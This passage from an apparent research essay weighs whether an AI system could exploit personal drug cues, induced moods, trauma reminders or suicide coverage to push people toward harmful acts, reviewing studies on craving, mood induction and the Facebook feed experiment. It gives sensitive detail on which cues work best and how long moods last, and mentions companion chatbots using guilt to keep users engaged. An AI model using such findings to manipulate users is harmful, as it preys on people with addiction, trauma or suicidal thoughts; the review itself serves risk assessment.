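For an attacker, the relevant figure is 2.28, from the studies that compared people's drug use after a drug cue with drug use after a neutral one. The larger figure, 3.01, shows that people who crave more when they see a cue go on to use more. Someone with a severe addiction will probably do both, even if the cue has no effect on their drug use. Consistent with this, the link was strongest in studies of people with a confirmed disorder. The meta-analysis acknowledges that experimenters can provoke a craving but cannot set its strength directly and see what follows.

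Suppose that 10% of a group would use a drug on a given day. Their odds are 10 to 90, or 0.111. An odds ratio of 1.31 raises the odds to 0.146, which means about 13% of the group would use the drug. An odds ratio of 2.28 raises them to 0.253, or about 20% of the group. So out of 100 people, between three and ten more would use the drug, and the other 90 or so would behave the same.

These two results are not directly comparable, because 1.31 is corrected for bias and covers all 237 studies, while 2.28 is uncorrected and covers only the exposure studies. If bias inflated both to the same degree on the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for odds ratios, the figure for exposure would fall to about 1.36, and the 10% would again rise to 13%.

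Both ratios average over different drugs, people and lengths of time, so neither is the effect of one cue on one person. Before the correction, the plausible range for the true odds ratio in a new study was 1.21 to 3.44. The association was stronger for drug use on the same day (2.37) than for later outcomes (1.63 to 1.73), and stronger for use in general (2.56) than for relapse in people who had stopped (1.72). Relapse, the outcome closest to the harm people fear from such an attack, had one of the weakest links with cues and craving.

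### What a screen can deliver

An AI system that reaches people through a phone can show pictures or film or describe a scene, but it can't put a real object, such as a whisky glass, in front of them. In the meta-analysis, the odds ratio was 3.42 for still images, 2.59 for real objects, 1.67 for imagined scenes, such as a description of a risky situation, and 1.35 for media such as films of drug use.

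The much higher figure for images than for film may reflect the size of the studies. The image studies averaged 57 participants each and the media studies about 500, and small studies are more prone to inflated results. Images also had a higher figure than real objects, but that difference was within chance. The categories also mix experiments that showed people a cue with studies that only related their reaction to later use. The 3.42 for images therefore does not mean that showing someone a picture more than triples their odds of taking a drug.

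Still, pictures on a small screen do produce craving outside the laboratory. *Evaluation of Cue Reactivity in the Natural Environment of Smokers Using Ecological Momentary Assessment* (2009) reports on 43 heavy smokers who carried handheld computers for eight days. Photographs and written scenes of smoking both raised craving more than neutral ones did. A follow-up with 66 daily smokers, *Cue-Reactivity in the Natural Environment of Cigarette Smokers* (2011), compared photographs with handling a real cigarette, and the photographs had the stronger effect. In both studies, participants had agreed to look at the pictures and rate their craving straight afterwards. People scrolling past the same pictures in a feed would probably pay them less attention.

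In *Cue reactivity and its relation to craving and relapse in alcohol dependence*, Witteman, Post and colleagues (2015) tested a more everyday cue, advertising, on 80 patients in a Dutch detoxification clinic. The patients watched two five-minute films, one of alcohol commercials and one of soft drink commercials, all for foreign brands so that nobody's favourite would distort the result. The alcohol scenes brought on craving and a measurable change in heart rhythm. After leaving the clinic, patients kept a diary of the alcohol advertisements they noticed, two days a week for five weeks. At five weeks and three months, the researchers asked them by telephone whether they had been drinking. Patients who had reacted strongly in the clinic were no more likely to relapse, and neither were those who noticed more advertisements.

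The follow-up included 68 patients, so the study was more likely to miss a correlation of 0.2 than detect it, and a modest effect could still exist. But these patients had severe alcohol problems, had just left treatment, and encountered alcohol cues every day. If such cues strongly influenced relapse, the effect should have been visible in this group.

### Cues from one person's own life

The feared attack depends on personal triggers, and drug cues can be highly personal. Many people who inject heroin share a cue such as a syringe, but one of them may also have a cue that is theirs alone, such as a cousin they used to inject with. Fatseas, Serre and colleagues (2015), in *Craving and substance use among patients with alcohol, tobacco, cannabis or heroin addiction*, studied both shared and personal cues in 132 outpatients who were starting treatment in France. They used ecological momentary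 assessment, which records feelings and behaviour in daily life through repeated short questionnaires, usually by phone. They first interviewed each patient to identify the objects, people and situations that went with that patient's own drug use. For two weeks, patients then answered questions on a mobile device four times a day about craving, drug use and any cues they had encountered.

Patients reported more craving when they had encountered a larger number of general cues. But as Oldt (2015) reported in a news article on the study, only the personal cues predicted a rise in craving over the following hours. Stronger craving in turn predicted later drug use. The indirect effect of cues on drug use through craving was reliably above zero, but its coefficient of 0.007 does not translate into a simple change in risk.

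This is the best evidence that personal cues matter in daily life, but it has a serious weakness. Patients came across the cues or sought them out, rather than being assigned them, and then decided whether to report them. *Does craving intensity influence cue exposure reports* (2015), by the same team (Serre, Fatseas and colleagues), tested whether craving predicted later cues in the same 132 patients and found that it did. After the researchers adjusted for drug use in the meantime, the link disappeared for general cues but remained for personal ones. Their explanation is that people who crave a drug notice more reminders of it. Another possibility is that someone who wants heroin goes to see the cousin. Either way, some of the link between personal cues and craving exists because craving leads to cues, whereas an attacker would need cues to cause craving.

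A later study from Bordeaux, *How much does craving contribute to use among substance users not attempting to abstain* (Auriacombe, Kervran and colleagues), did not find that personal cues predicted later craving. It followed 19 people at a needle exchange, who did not have to be trying to stop using drugs. Most used cocaine or other stimulants. The sample is too small to settle much, and the participants' craving already averaged more than 5 on a 7-point scale, which left little room for a cue to raise it. But the result is a reason not to generalize from patients who have just begun treatment to everyone who takes drugs.

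Experiments avoid the problem of direction because the researcher decides who sees what. *The impact of imagining personalized versus standardized urge scenarios on cigarette craving* has the most careful design in this area. Sixty smokers described situations from their own lives, which the researchers turned into short scripts for them to imagine. Each smoker also imagined standard scripts and, as a control, scripts from another smoker's life. The other smoker's scripts were as specific as the smoker's own, so any difference between the two must come from personal history and not from richer detail. Smokers found their own scripts more vivid, which suggests that the personalisation worked, but a more vivid scene does not necessarily increase craving.

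Studies with photographs give clearer support. In *Bringing the real world into the laboratory*, 72 smokers photographed places where they did and did not smoke, then rated these pictures alongside standard ones of other places. Including places where they did not smoke helps separate the effect of a place's link to smoking from the pleasure of recognizing it. Later work by the same team reported that personal cues provoke stronger reactions than standard ones. The published plan for a newer study of tobacco shops, *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment, Geolocation Tracking, and Neuroimaging to Assess Effects of Tobacco Retail Exposure on Smoking Behavior*, also summarizes the earlier findings as showing that the bus stop where a smoker has the first cigarette of the day evokes more craving than an unfamiliar one.

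That comparison may slightly overstate the advantage of personal cues. A stranger's bus stop has never been paired with this smoker's cigarettes, so under conditioning theory there is no reason to expect it to bring on craving. A harder test would compare the smoker's own bus stop with a generic cue that every smoker has learned, such as a lit cigarette.

*Smokers' Self-Report and Behavioral Reactivity to Combined Personal Smoking Cues* (Conklin, Coffman and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot experiment that used personal cues and measured smoking as well as craving. Fifteen daily smokers who were not trying to quit photographed places and people they smoked around, and others they didn't. In the laboratory, they saw a photograph of a place that filled most of a wall and, on a monitor, a face from that place. A table held either a cigarette of the smoker's own brand and a lighter, or a pencil,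 a notepad and an eraser. After four viewings, the pictures continued for 12 minutes while the participants were free to smoke.

The smoking cues raised craving by *d* = 0.88. Participants also lit up sooner and inhaled more smoke, with an effect of 0.60 in each case. But every smoking cue was personal, and the comparison was with personal cues unrelated to smoking. The results therefore show that a full set of smoking cues affects smokers, but not whether personalizing the cues added to the effect of the cigarette and lighter on the table.

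In the same experiment, each participant was tested both after smoking as usual and after 12 hours without a cigarette. Abstaining raised craving by 1.74, about twice the effect of the cues, and its effect on how soon people lit up was more than three times that of the cues. The cues had less effect even though they were built from each person's own life, with that person's help and after a long interview.

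Personal cues probably bring on more craving than generic ones, but how much more is uncertain. Much of the laboratory evidence comes from one research group, and the daily-life evidence is mixed. Betts and colleagues found that personalisation was one of the features associated with differences in craving between experiments. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of personalisation, because experiments with personal cues also tend to differ in their equipment, their participants and the time spent with each participant. There is even less evidence that personal cues lead to more drug use than generic ones.

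### Smokers who do not respond

A cue can raise craving on average without raising it in everyone. A preregistered 2021 analysis pooled seven studies with 672 daily smokers, all deprived of nicotine, and counted how many responded individually. After exposure to a smoking cue, 69% reported a stronger urge to smoke and 31% did not.

Almost a third of the second group had already given the highest possible rating before the cue appeared, so their rating could not rise. The usual way of analyzing such experiments therefore makes cues look less effective than they are. But it is hard to see what a cue would add for a smoker whose urge is already at the maximum. About 21% of all the smokers, or nearly one in four of those who could have reported a stronger urge, did not report one and seem to have been unaffected under conditions designed to produce craving.

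The experiments also offer no easy way to identify strong responders. Betts and colleagues found no significant relationship between the strength of the effect and gender, the number of cigarettes people smoked a day, whether they wanted treatment, or whether they had been abstaining. The 2022 meta-analysis, however, found a stronger link between cues or craving and later use in men (2.61) than in women (1.82), though few studies reported the sexes separately. *Ecological momentary assessments and interventions for youth substance use across clinical settings*, a 2026 review, concludes that what precedes drug use among young people differs considerably by substance and clinical setting. Company, time of day, earlier use and low mood were among the more frequent factors.

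### From a craving to taking the drug

For most of this field's history, researchers measured craving and inferred smoking or drinking from it. *Examining the Relationship Between Cue-induced Craving and Actual Smoking* (2015) noted that far fewer studies had checked whether cues changed how much people smoked. In the pilot by Conklin and colleagues, deprived smokers with stronger cravings lit a cigarette sooner (a correlation of −0.57 between craving and waiting time), but craving did not predict how much smoke they inhaled. When they had recently smoked, craving predicted neither the wait nor the amount inhaled. These smokers had a cigarette in front of them, permission to smoke it and no plan to quit, whereas a person trying to stay off a drug has to find it first and has reasons not to.

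Reactions in the laboratory may not carry over to the same person's daily life. *Does laboratory cue reactivity correlate with real-world craving and smoking responses to cues* (2015) tested 190 daily smokers with five kinds of cue, including cigarettes, alcohol and induced bad moods. The smokers then recorded their craving and circumstances about 130 times each over three weeks. If some people are especially sensitive to alcohol cues, for example, they should have stood out in both settings. The 40 correlations between laboratory and daily-life reactions averaged 0.03. Only one was significantly above zero, about what chance would produce.

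Measurement error explains some of this. A person's sensitivity to a cue is the difference between two noisy ratings, and noise pushes correlations toward zero. Even so, the result weakens the case that a system could discover someone's weak point by watching how they react in one setting and then exploit it in another. The smokers differed from one another in both settings, but a person's reaction in one barely predicted their reaction in the other.

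Craving predicts drug use better when researchers track it in daily life. Serre, Gauld and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of substance use during treatment for addiction*, analyzed 8,260 questionnaires from 211 outpatients in France. Stronger craving at one point in the day predicted drug use at the next, even after allowing for mood, cues and medication, but the correlation was only about 0.1. Patients' confidence that they could resist predicted use nearly as well (−0.07), and more confident patients later reported less craving and fewer cues. Craving and low confidence both predicted drug use better than exposure to cues did, so a cue may matter less than whether the patient expects to cope with it.

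Drug trials offer another way to test whether craving after a cue drives people to drink. If it does, medicines that dull the craving should also reduce the drinking. Nieto, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging meta-regression to test if medication effects on cue-induced craving are associated*, compared 36 laboratory studies with 139 clinical trials. They found no significant relationship between how well a medicine reduced cue-induced craving and how well it reduced heavy drinking or helped people abstain. Naltrexone, an approved treatment, reduced both craving and drinking to some extent. Memantine reduced craving after a cue by *d* = 0.45, but patients taking it in trials drank slightly more heavily than those taking a placebo, a difference well within chance.

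Only nine medicines had been tested in both kinds of study, and the trend ran in the expected direction, so this result is far from proving that craving is irrelevant. It is still evidence against treating a cue's effect on craving as a substitute for measuring its effect on drinking. The 2022 meta-analysis and these later studies are compatible if craving has a real but small effect on what people do, alongside habit, opportunity, withdrawal and the person's own resolve.

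### Brain scans as predictors

Some researchers hope that the brain's reaction to a cue will reveal more than a rating on a scale. A brain scan can't easily be part of a covert attack, but it could show whether some people have a sensitivity that self-reports miss.

Evohr, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Cue-Elicited Brain Activity and Treatment Outcomes in Substance Use Disorders*, pooled 51 brain-imaging studies in which patients looked at drug cues. The patients' brains reliably responded differently to drug cues than to neutral ones. Only 14 of the studies, with 456 patients in total, examined whether a patient's response before treatment predicted the outcome. Patients did better if they had shown less activity in the insula, a region involved in sensing the state of the body, and in parts of the cingulate cortex. In one neighbouring part of the cingulate, however, more activity was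 associated with a better outcome.

Evohr and colleagues consider these measures promising, but their own checks found signs of selective reporting in three of the brain regions that predicted outcome. They could also include only studies that reported the coordinates of an effect in the brain, which favours studies that found one. The studies averaged 33 patients each, a small sample for predicting outcomes.

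In the September 2026 meta-analysis *What can case-control comparisons of neural drug cue reactivity tell us about addiction?*, Fascher, Krasowski and Muehlhan looked for places in the brain where people with a substance use disorder react more to drug cues than other people do. Across 23 studies and 794 patients, they found one reliable spot, in the ventral anterior cingulate cortex. They found none in the striatum, a part of the reward system where influential theories of addiction predict an exaggerated response to drug cues. Individual studies have linked activity in the striatum to relapse, and one suggested that it predicted relapse better than interviews and questionnaires. But Fascher and colleagues describe a field that has trouble repeating its results and turning them into anything a clinic can use. For now, asking people how much they want the drug is cheaper than scanning them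 and has more evidence behind it.

### Food and gambling

Food cues seem to work in much the same way. The 2022 meta-analysis followed an earlier one by the same researchers, which pooled studies of food and concluded that reactions to food cues, and food craving, predict eating and weight. The same people may also be sensitive to both kinds of cue. Mahler and de Wit (2010), in *Cue-Reactors*, showed smoking and food pictures to 15 smokers who had gone without cigarettes or food, and those who craved cigarettes most after the smoking pictures also craved food most after the food pictures. With only 15 people, the study is weak evidence, but the idea is worth testing. Everyone has learned to associate certain cues with food, so food cues can affect far more people than heroin cues can, though giving in to a food craving usually does much less harm.

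The evidence on gambling is less direct. *The Craving-Manager smartphone app designed to diagnose substance use/addictive disorders, and manage craving and individual predictors of relapse* treats craving as a major factor in relapse for behavioural addictions as well as drugs. That would fit the conditioning account, since a betting logo or the sound of a slot machine can accompany winning as reliably as a lighter accompanies nicotine. But a link between craving and relapse in gamblers doesn't show that a picture of a roulette wheel makes them bet, and neither do the odds ratios for drugs. A cue could be more dangerous in online gambling, because the cue and the bet can be on the same screen, which leaves very little time for the urge to pass.

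## Changing a person's mood and what it does to their choices

Everyone has moods, so an attack through mood could in principle reach anybody, whereas a drug cue works only on someone with a history of using the drug. Psychologists have good evidence that one person can deliberately change another's mood, but much weaker evidence that the new mood changes what the other person does.

### Changing a mood on purpose

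An affect induction is a procedure meant to change a person's mood, such as showing them a sad film, playing them music or asking them to recall a painful memory. Participants rate their mood before and after, or researchers compare them with people who saw something neutral. *The Manipulation of Affect* (Joseph, Chan and colleagues, 2020) pooled 874 samples with 53,509 people and found an average effect of 1.32, nearly twice the effect of smoking cues on craving. In a comparison of two groups, an effect of that size means about 91% of the people who went through the procedure would feel more of the intended emotion than the average person who did not.

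Bad moods are easier to produce than good ones. *Inducing Positive Affect and Orientations to Happiness* (Mageras, McGinn and Quigley, 2026) gives Joseph's effect sizes as 1.59 for negative moods and 0.91 for positive ones. For positive moods, film clips and recalling one's own past had effect sizes above 0.90, while jokes, and music without instructions about what to feel, had effect sizes below 0.50. *Experimental Research on Schema Modes* (Krans, Hilgefort and Lobbestael, 2026) reports that, across all emotions, film clips with such instructions worked best and were about eight times as effective as cartoons, the weakest material. A separate analysis of 45 film studies, *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states*, also found large effects, from 1.22 to 1.77.

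Most of these participants had volunteered to sit through the material, and many were trying to feel what the researchers asked them to feel. Results can be much weaker when people watch at home. Mageras and colleagues showed 166 people online a cheerful or moving film scene, and their average happiness rose from 65 to 71 on a 100-point scale. The study reports this as *d* = 0.43, which is the gain divided by the spread of individual changes. The gain is only about 0.21 when divided by the spread of people's starting moods. 35% of participants gained 10 points or more.

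Participants may report some of the change in mood out of politeness, since anyone who looks at photographs of famine victims while mournful music plays can guess what answer the researchers expect. Moulds, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures*, tested this by showing happy, sad or neutral pictures with matching sound to 121 people and asking half of them to rate every picture. The rating task narrowed the gap between the happy and sad groups. Guessing cannot be the whole explanation, because both halves saw the same kinds of material and the task should have made no difference if participants were only reporting the mood they thought the researchers wanted.

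Some of the mood change that participants report may not be real. Moulds and colleagues suggest that people who only watched may have described the pictures' mood instead of their own, which would exaggerate the usual results. Face-reading software detected no difference between the groups, though such software is poor at detecting sadness. Joseph and colleagues also found that mood inductions worked better when researchers didn't hide the purpose. Perhaps cooperating deepens the mood, or perhaps people who know the aim give more obliging answers. Neither would help an attacker, who has to hide the aim and gains nothing from an obliging answer.

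Induced moods don't last long. In a 2021 experiment, 401 students listened to sad music, recalled a sad memory, did both, or went through a neutral version of one of these. By most definitions of a sad mood, it was gone within four minutes. *Valence lasts longer than arousal* gives more support for lasting effects. It found that people who had watched unpleasant clips still felt worse after a computer task than people who had watched pleasant ones. But this comparison between a bad mood and a good one doesn't show how far either group was from its ordinary mood. An attacker relying on a single sad clip would probably have to give the target a chance to take the harmful action within minutes, or keep renewing the mood.

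Researchers know much less about the effects of repeatedly inducing a mood over weeks. *Towards a Theory of Affect and Software Developers' Performance* (2016) suggests that inductions lasting days or months might be more effective but would raise serious ethical questions, which may be why psychologists have not run them. The laboratory evidence is therefore a poor guide to how months of discouragement would affect someone.

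Hidden cues look unpromising even for changing mood. A meta-analysis of 22 studies with 2,159 people examined how mood changes when people repeatedly see pleasant or unpleasant words and pictures without being asked to judge them. Visible material moved mood in the expected direction, but material shown too briefly to notice moved it the opposite way, so that pleasant items left people feeling slightly worse. Large preregistered experiments still need to confirm that reversal, but the finding gives an attacker no reason to prefer hidden cues.

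### A person's own memories against a standard film

The feared attack depends on a cue from someone's own life moving them more than one chosen for everybody. For mood, the evidence mostly doesn't support this. Mageras and colleagues report that in Joseph's analysis, film clips outperformed methods based on personal memories or imagination. That analysis compared results from different experiments, whose participants and procedures also differed. Mageras and colleagues also cite experiments in which personal material produced stronger feeling, particularly happiness, so the question isn't settled.

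Their own study directly tested a crude form of personalisation. A questionnaire sorted people by whether they found happiness mainly in pleasure, in meaning or in absorbing activity, and about half then saw a film scene that suited their type. Happiness rose by 5.1 points in the matched group and 5.6 in the unmatched one. Most people who took the questionnaire had no dominant type, so the categories may have been too broad. Knowing that a man values meaning is also much less specific than knowing which song his father used to sing.

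Personal memories come closer to the feared attack. *Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation* (Fernández-Pérez, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues, 2025) pooled nine studies with 797 people who recalled events from their own lives. Happy memories reduced bad feelings by 0.92 and raised good ones by 0.70. Unhappy memories raised bad feelings by 1.07, but that estimate comes from only three experiments and has a plausible range of −0.99 to 3.14. Neutral material also lowered bad feelings, by 0.43. People evidently calm down a little during an experiment whatever they are asked to remember, so comparing their mood before and after overstates the effect of happy memories.

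Two experiments in that review compared personal photographs with stock ones. In both, participants watched a distressing film scene and then used pictures to bring back happy memories. Among 40 older adults, personal and stock pictures repaired mood equally well. In the other experiment, personal photographs reduced bad feelings more than stock ones did. A stock picture of a beach can remind someone of their own honeymoon, so the picture may not need to be personal even though the memory does.

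In the experiment with 401 students, the procedures that used memories produced the longest-lasting sadness. Personal memories may therefore prolong a mood without making it stronger. But in nearly all of these studies, participants chose the memory themselves and deliberately dwelt on it. An attacker would have to guess the right memory and hope the person didn't start thinking about something else.

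### Mood and spending

The best-known claim about how sadness changes behaviour is that it makes people spend more. In *Misery Is Not Miserly*, a 2008 experiment on 33 people, those who had watched a sad film clip offered an average of $2.11 for a water bottle, while those who had watched a neutral one offered $0.56. Sadness raised spending only in people who were focused on themselves. The proposed explanation is that sad, self-focused people feel diminished and buy things to make up for it.

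*The Misery-Is-Not-Miserly Effect Revisited* (Garg, Williams and Lerner, 2018) repeated the test in a new setting and found the effect again. The combined effect size, including the original result, was *d* = 0.43. Garg and colleagues also describe the effect as occurring without buyers' awareness, which an attacker would want. But Jennifer Lerner had helped to discover the effect. In behavioural priming, original researchers often replicated their own findings and independent teams never did, which is a reason to wait for a large independent replication here. Even if the result holds, it concerns a dollar or two for a cheap object already on offer.

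Studies in real shops have found the opposite. *Good and bad shopping vibes* (Babin and Darden, 1996) found that happier shoppers spent more, and a 2025 field study by the marketing researcher Evan Polman repeated it with the same result. Polman's assistants also rated how practical each purchase was. According to MediaCat's *Shopping study challenges retail therapy theory*, people tended to spend more on luxuries when happy and more on necessities when sad. This might reconcile the two sets of findings, since a water bottle is practical. However, these shoppers weren't assigned a mood, and a successful shopping trip could have cheered them up. If the pattern is real, an attacker who wanted someone to waste money would do better to put them in a good mood.

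### Mood and risk

Research on risk-taking is more extensive but no more encouraging for an attacker. *Emotions and financial risk‐taking in the lab* (2023) collected 114 effects from 26 articles, and its working-paper version found that sadness and fear made people slightly more cautious. Psychologist Daniel Bennett and colleagues repeatedly sampled people's moods during a gambling task, in experiments with 329 and 524 people, and found the opposite, that people took more risks when they felt worse. These moods varied naturally, so the disagreement could reflect the difference between feeling bad about the game and feeling bad about a film. An attacker still couldn't be sure whether a bad mood would make someone more or less cautious.

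The most informative test is a preregistered experiment with 7,000 people recruited online. Participants watched film clips meant to make them calm, happy, anxious, sad, or a mixture of sad, angry and disgusted, then made choices about risk with real money. A control group made the same choices without watching clips, and another group only rated the clips. The clips changed the intended emotions by large amounts, but the researchers found no evidence that they changed risk-taking. If the groups were of equal size, about a thousand each, a comparison between any two had an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as *d* = 0.13, so any effect on risk-taking was probably small.

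Some people might still be unusually susceptible, but the traits that psychologists can measure do little to identify them. *Emotion related impulsivity and risky decision making* analyzed 51 studies, with 14,957 participants in total, of people who tend to act rashly when they are emotional. They did take more risks, but the correlation was only 0.086, where 1 would be perfect. In a separate experiment on learning from rewards and punishments, induced moods had no overall effect on whether people approached or avoided things. The effect depended on gender and on how inhibited people said they were.

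### Bad moods and drug use

Drug use should be easier to influence through a bad mood, because many people have already learned to smoke or drink for relief. In 2013 Bryan Heckman and colleagues pooled laboratory experiments on smokers and found that inducing a bad mood increased craving, with an effect size of about 0.47, which was smaller than the effect of smoking cues. A 2018 meta-analysis by Konrad Bresin and colleagues found that bad moods also modestly increased craving for alcohol and drinking in the laboratory.

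*Ecological momentary assessment and mediation analyses reveal relationships between affect, craving*, a 2025 analysis, followed 36 outpatients in addiction treatment, who reported their mood, craving and drug use on their phones three times a day for two weeks. When patients felt worse than usual, they craved more, and when they craved more, they were more likely to have used a drug by the next questionnaire. Good moods had the reverse effect. The coefficients for the whole path from mood through craving to drug use were small, 0.08 for bad moods and −0.04 for good ones, and do not convert into a simple change in risk.

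The evidence is weaker for the first step in that path, from bad mood to craving. Patients reported both in the same questionnaire, and craving a drug they are trying to give up is unpleasant in itself, so the data would look the same if craving worsened their mood and mood had no effect. Even if the bad mood does come first, it usually has a cause, such as a quarrel or a debt, that may lead to drug use in other ways and that a sad video would not create.

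Bad moods also differ in their effects. *Examining within- and between-person facets of negative affect* (2023) reports a study in which 50 students in recovery from addiction kept a diary for three weeks. They craved drugs more on days when they felt unusually angry, afraid or sad, but not on days when they felt guilty. The study was small and covered one group, mostly young men, but the finding about guilt is of some interest because companion chatbots have used guilt to keep people talking.

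In the largest study of alcohol use in daily life, people were no more likely to drink on days when they felt bad, contrary to the common belief that people drink to relieve sadness. They were more likely to drink, and to drink heavily, on days when they felt good. For this study, in 2023, Jonas Dora and colleagues combined the original data from 69 studies in which 12,394 people recorded their mood and drinking day by day. Most participants didn't have a severe alcohol problem, and daily averages can miss a sharp drop in mood an hour before a drink. Still, the study offers little evidence that someone could make ordinary drinkers drink more by saddening them.

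A vivid memory of taking a drug doesn't always bring on a craving either. In *Substance‐related intrusive memories in cocaine use disorder*, a 2026 study, 43 people used their phones to report such memories as they happened. In 42% of the 360 episodes, the memory came without a craving. Episodes with a craving were more distressing, and people were far more likely to report getting hold of cocaine, with an odds ratio of about 20. This suggests that a reminder has little effect on what people do if it stirs a memory but no craving. The odds ratio doesn't measure the effect of a reminder, though, since someone already on the way to buy cocaine will naturally report a craving.

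### The Facebook experiment

In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week without telling them. Adam Kramer, a researcher at the company, and two academics published the results in 2014. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. The feed then left out some of their friends' positive posts for one group of users, and some of the negative posts for another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user, but stayed visible on the friend's own page. Control groups lost a similar number of posts at random.

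The researchers then counted emotional words in what the users themselves wrote. As *Manipulating emotions for ground truth emotion analysis* (2020) describes, people who saw fewer positive words tended to write fewer positive and more negative ones, and vice versa. The changes were tiny:

| Posts removed from the feed | Change in users' positive words | Change in users' negative words |
|---|---|---|
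| Positive | −0.10 percentage points (*d* = 0.02) | +0.04 points (*d* = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 points (*d* = 0.008) | −0.07 points (*d* = 0.02) |

The largest of these is one fewer positive word per thousand. Users wrote an average of about 177 words during the week, so a typical user would have written one fewer positive word in five or six weeks. With a *d* of 0.02, about 50.8% of one group scores beyond the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Distinguishing an effect this small from chance requires a very large sample.

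Kramer's team replied that small effects add up, and that even a *d* of 0.001 would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. That is reasonable if the concern is the tone of a whole network. But it doesn't make any one person easier to control, because the total is large only when a barely measurable change is multiplied across a huge number of people.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about mood than its fame suggests. Users may have copied their friends' tone without sharing their feelings, and someone who sees gloomy posts may hold back good news out of tact. Ethan Kross and colleagues later found that counts of emotional words in people's Facebook posts did not track how those people said they felt. Nobody measured whether users' behavior changed in any way other than how they wrote.

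The Facebook experiment didn't test tailored cues. The software removed posts using a general list of words, without any information about what mattered to each user. Someone whose mother has just died might be unmoved by the word "sad" and shaken by a photograph of a hospital. A few people could also have reacted strongly without changing the average much. The experiment showed that a week of weak, untargeted cues has very little effect on a typical user. A system with detailed information about each person might do better, but we can't tell from this experiment how much better.

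### Reminders of trauma

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is the clearest case of an individual emotional trigger, because reminders of one terrible event can set off intense fear in the person who lived through it. Researchers study this with script-driven imagery. They interview a patient about the trauma, record a short description of it, and play it back while the patient imagines the scene. Meanwhile, they measure the patient's heart rate, sweating and facial tension. In 1987, Roger Pitman and colleagues showed that Vietnam veterans with PTSD reacted more strongly to scripts of their own combat experiences than combat veterans without the disorder did to theirs. Other teams have since replicated this result repeatedly.

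Even scripts based on patients' own accounts of their trauma don't produce the same reaction in everyone. In 1998 Terence Keane and colleagues tested more than a thousand Vietnam veterans, and bodily responses to reminders of combat correctly identified only about two thirds of those with current PTSD. Ruth Lanius and colleagues, who combined the scripts with brain scans, found that about 70% of patients relived the event and their hearts beat faster, while about 30% felt detached or numb and their heart rate did not rise.

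Experiments on people with personality disorders have had similar results. Krans and colleagues found only five attempts to induce the emotional states that a treatment called schema therapy describes, such as feeling abandoned or enraged. In one experiment, patients watched scenes of child abuse for ten minutes. Those with borderline personality disorder became more emotionally detached, while those with anxious personality disorders became less detached. A later study with clips from the same film did not reproduce the decrease in detachment. In another experiment, nine patients at a forensic psychiatric centre acted out painful scenes from their lives with a therapist. They became more vulnerable, but even the session designed to make them angry did not make them significantly angrier.

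These therapists knew their patients, had their cooperation and could watch them in the room, yet they still struggled to control which emotion came up. Controlling what a person does next is harder still. Someone just reminded of an assault might cry, call a friend, go numb, pour a drink or close the app. Avoiding reminders is a symptom of PTSD, so the most likely reaction to a chatbot that keeps bringing up the event is to stop using it. Repeated reminders don't reliably increase distress either. In prolonged exposure, an established treatment for PTSD, patients go over the memory repeatedly with a therapist, and most become less distressed. A hostile system would offer none of the safety and support that therapy depends on, so its effect could be quite different.

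The most worrying finding is that reminders of trauma can make people with both PTSD and an addiction crave the drug, even when the reminders don't involve it. In 2002 Scott Coffey and colleagues had people with PTSD who were dependent on alcohol or cocaine listen to scripts about their own trauma, and the scripts increased their craving. They had probably often used the drug to escape the memory. The experiment measured craving, not use, and craving only weakly predicts use. But unlike most people, these patients have learned to respond to distress with a particular harmful act.

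Trauma reminders can still harm someone with PTSD without changing their choices, because an hour of terror is a harm in itself. An attacker who only wanted to cause suffering could stop once the person's inner state had changed, which is the step in the chain with the best evidence.

### News of suicide

Research on news coverage offers the strongest evidence that exposure to a message can be followed by an act as grave as suicide. In 2020 Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled studies of suicide rates before and after news coverage. Suicides rose by 13% (plausible range 8% to 18%) in roughly the month after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. The rise was larger among deaths that resembled the celebrity's, which makes coincidence less likely. For ordinary reports about suicide, the change per article was close to zero.

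These studies compare whole populations before and after an event, so they can't separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of grief over the death. They also usually don't show whether the people who later died had seen the coverage. Still, the same pattern appears in many countries, and most researchers in the field accept that some of the link is causal.

A 13% rise is serious for public health, although it barely changes any one person's risk. At recent American rates, it would mean roughly one additional death in a month for every 600,000 people. The risk is concentrated among people who were already vulnerable. After a celebrity's suicide in Taiwan, Andrew Cheng and colleagues interviewed 438 patients with depression who had seen the coverage. About 39% said it had influenced their own suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and 24 had attempted suicide. The influence was greatest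 among those who were severely depressed or had recently made an attempt. The study had no comparison group, and people in despair may look for a reason afterwards, so the coverage did not necessarily cause those 24 attempts.

People affected by coverage of a suicide know what they have read, and some identify with the person who died, so the influence doesn't depend on a secret or personal cue. The coverage seems to make suicide feel nearer or more acceptable to people who were already considering it, and there is no sign that it gives the idea to people who were well.

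Media stories can also help. In 2022, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled randomized experiments and found that vulnerable people had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts (by about 0.22 standard deviations) after reading or watching accounts of someone coping with a suicidal crisis.

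## How an AI could find out what affects a person

People differ in what upsets them and what makes them crave a drug, so an attacker has to find a person's triggers before exploiting them. An AI system might be used to identify a lasting attribute (such as age or personality), a diagnosis (such as depression), or a passing state (such as how sad the person feels at a particular moment). Published systems are good at identifying many lasting attributes but poor at identifying passing states, unless the person keeps reporting how they feel.

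### What people tell chatbots

People often tell an AI system what affects them, so it doesn't have to infer it. In 2024 Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues examined real conversations with chatbots and found that users volunteered specific drug habits and detailed sexual preferences. Identifying details also appeared in unexpected places, including 48% of translation requests. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people.

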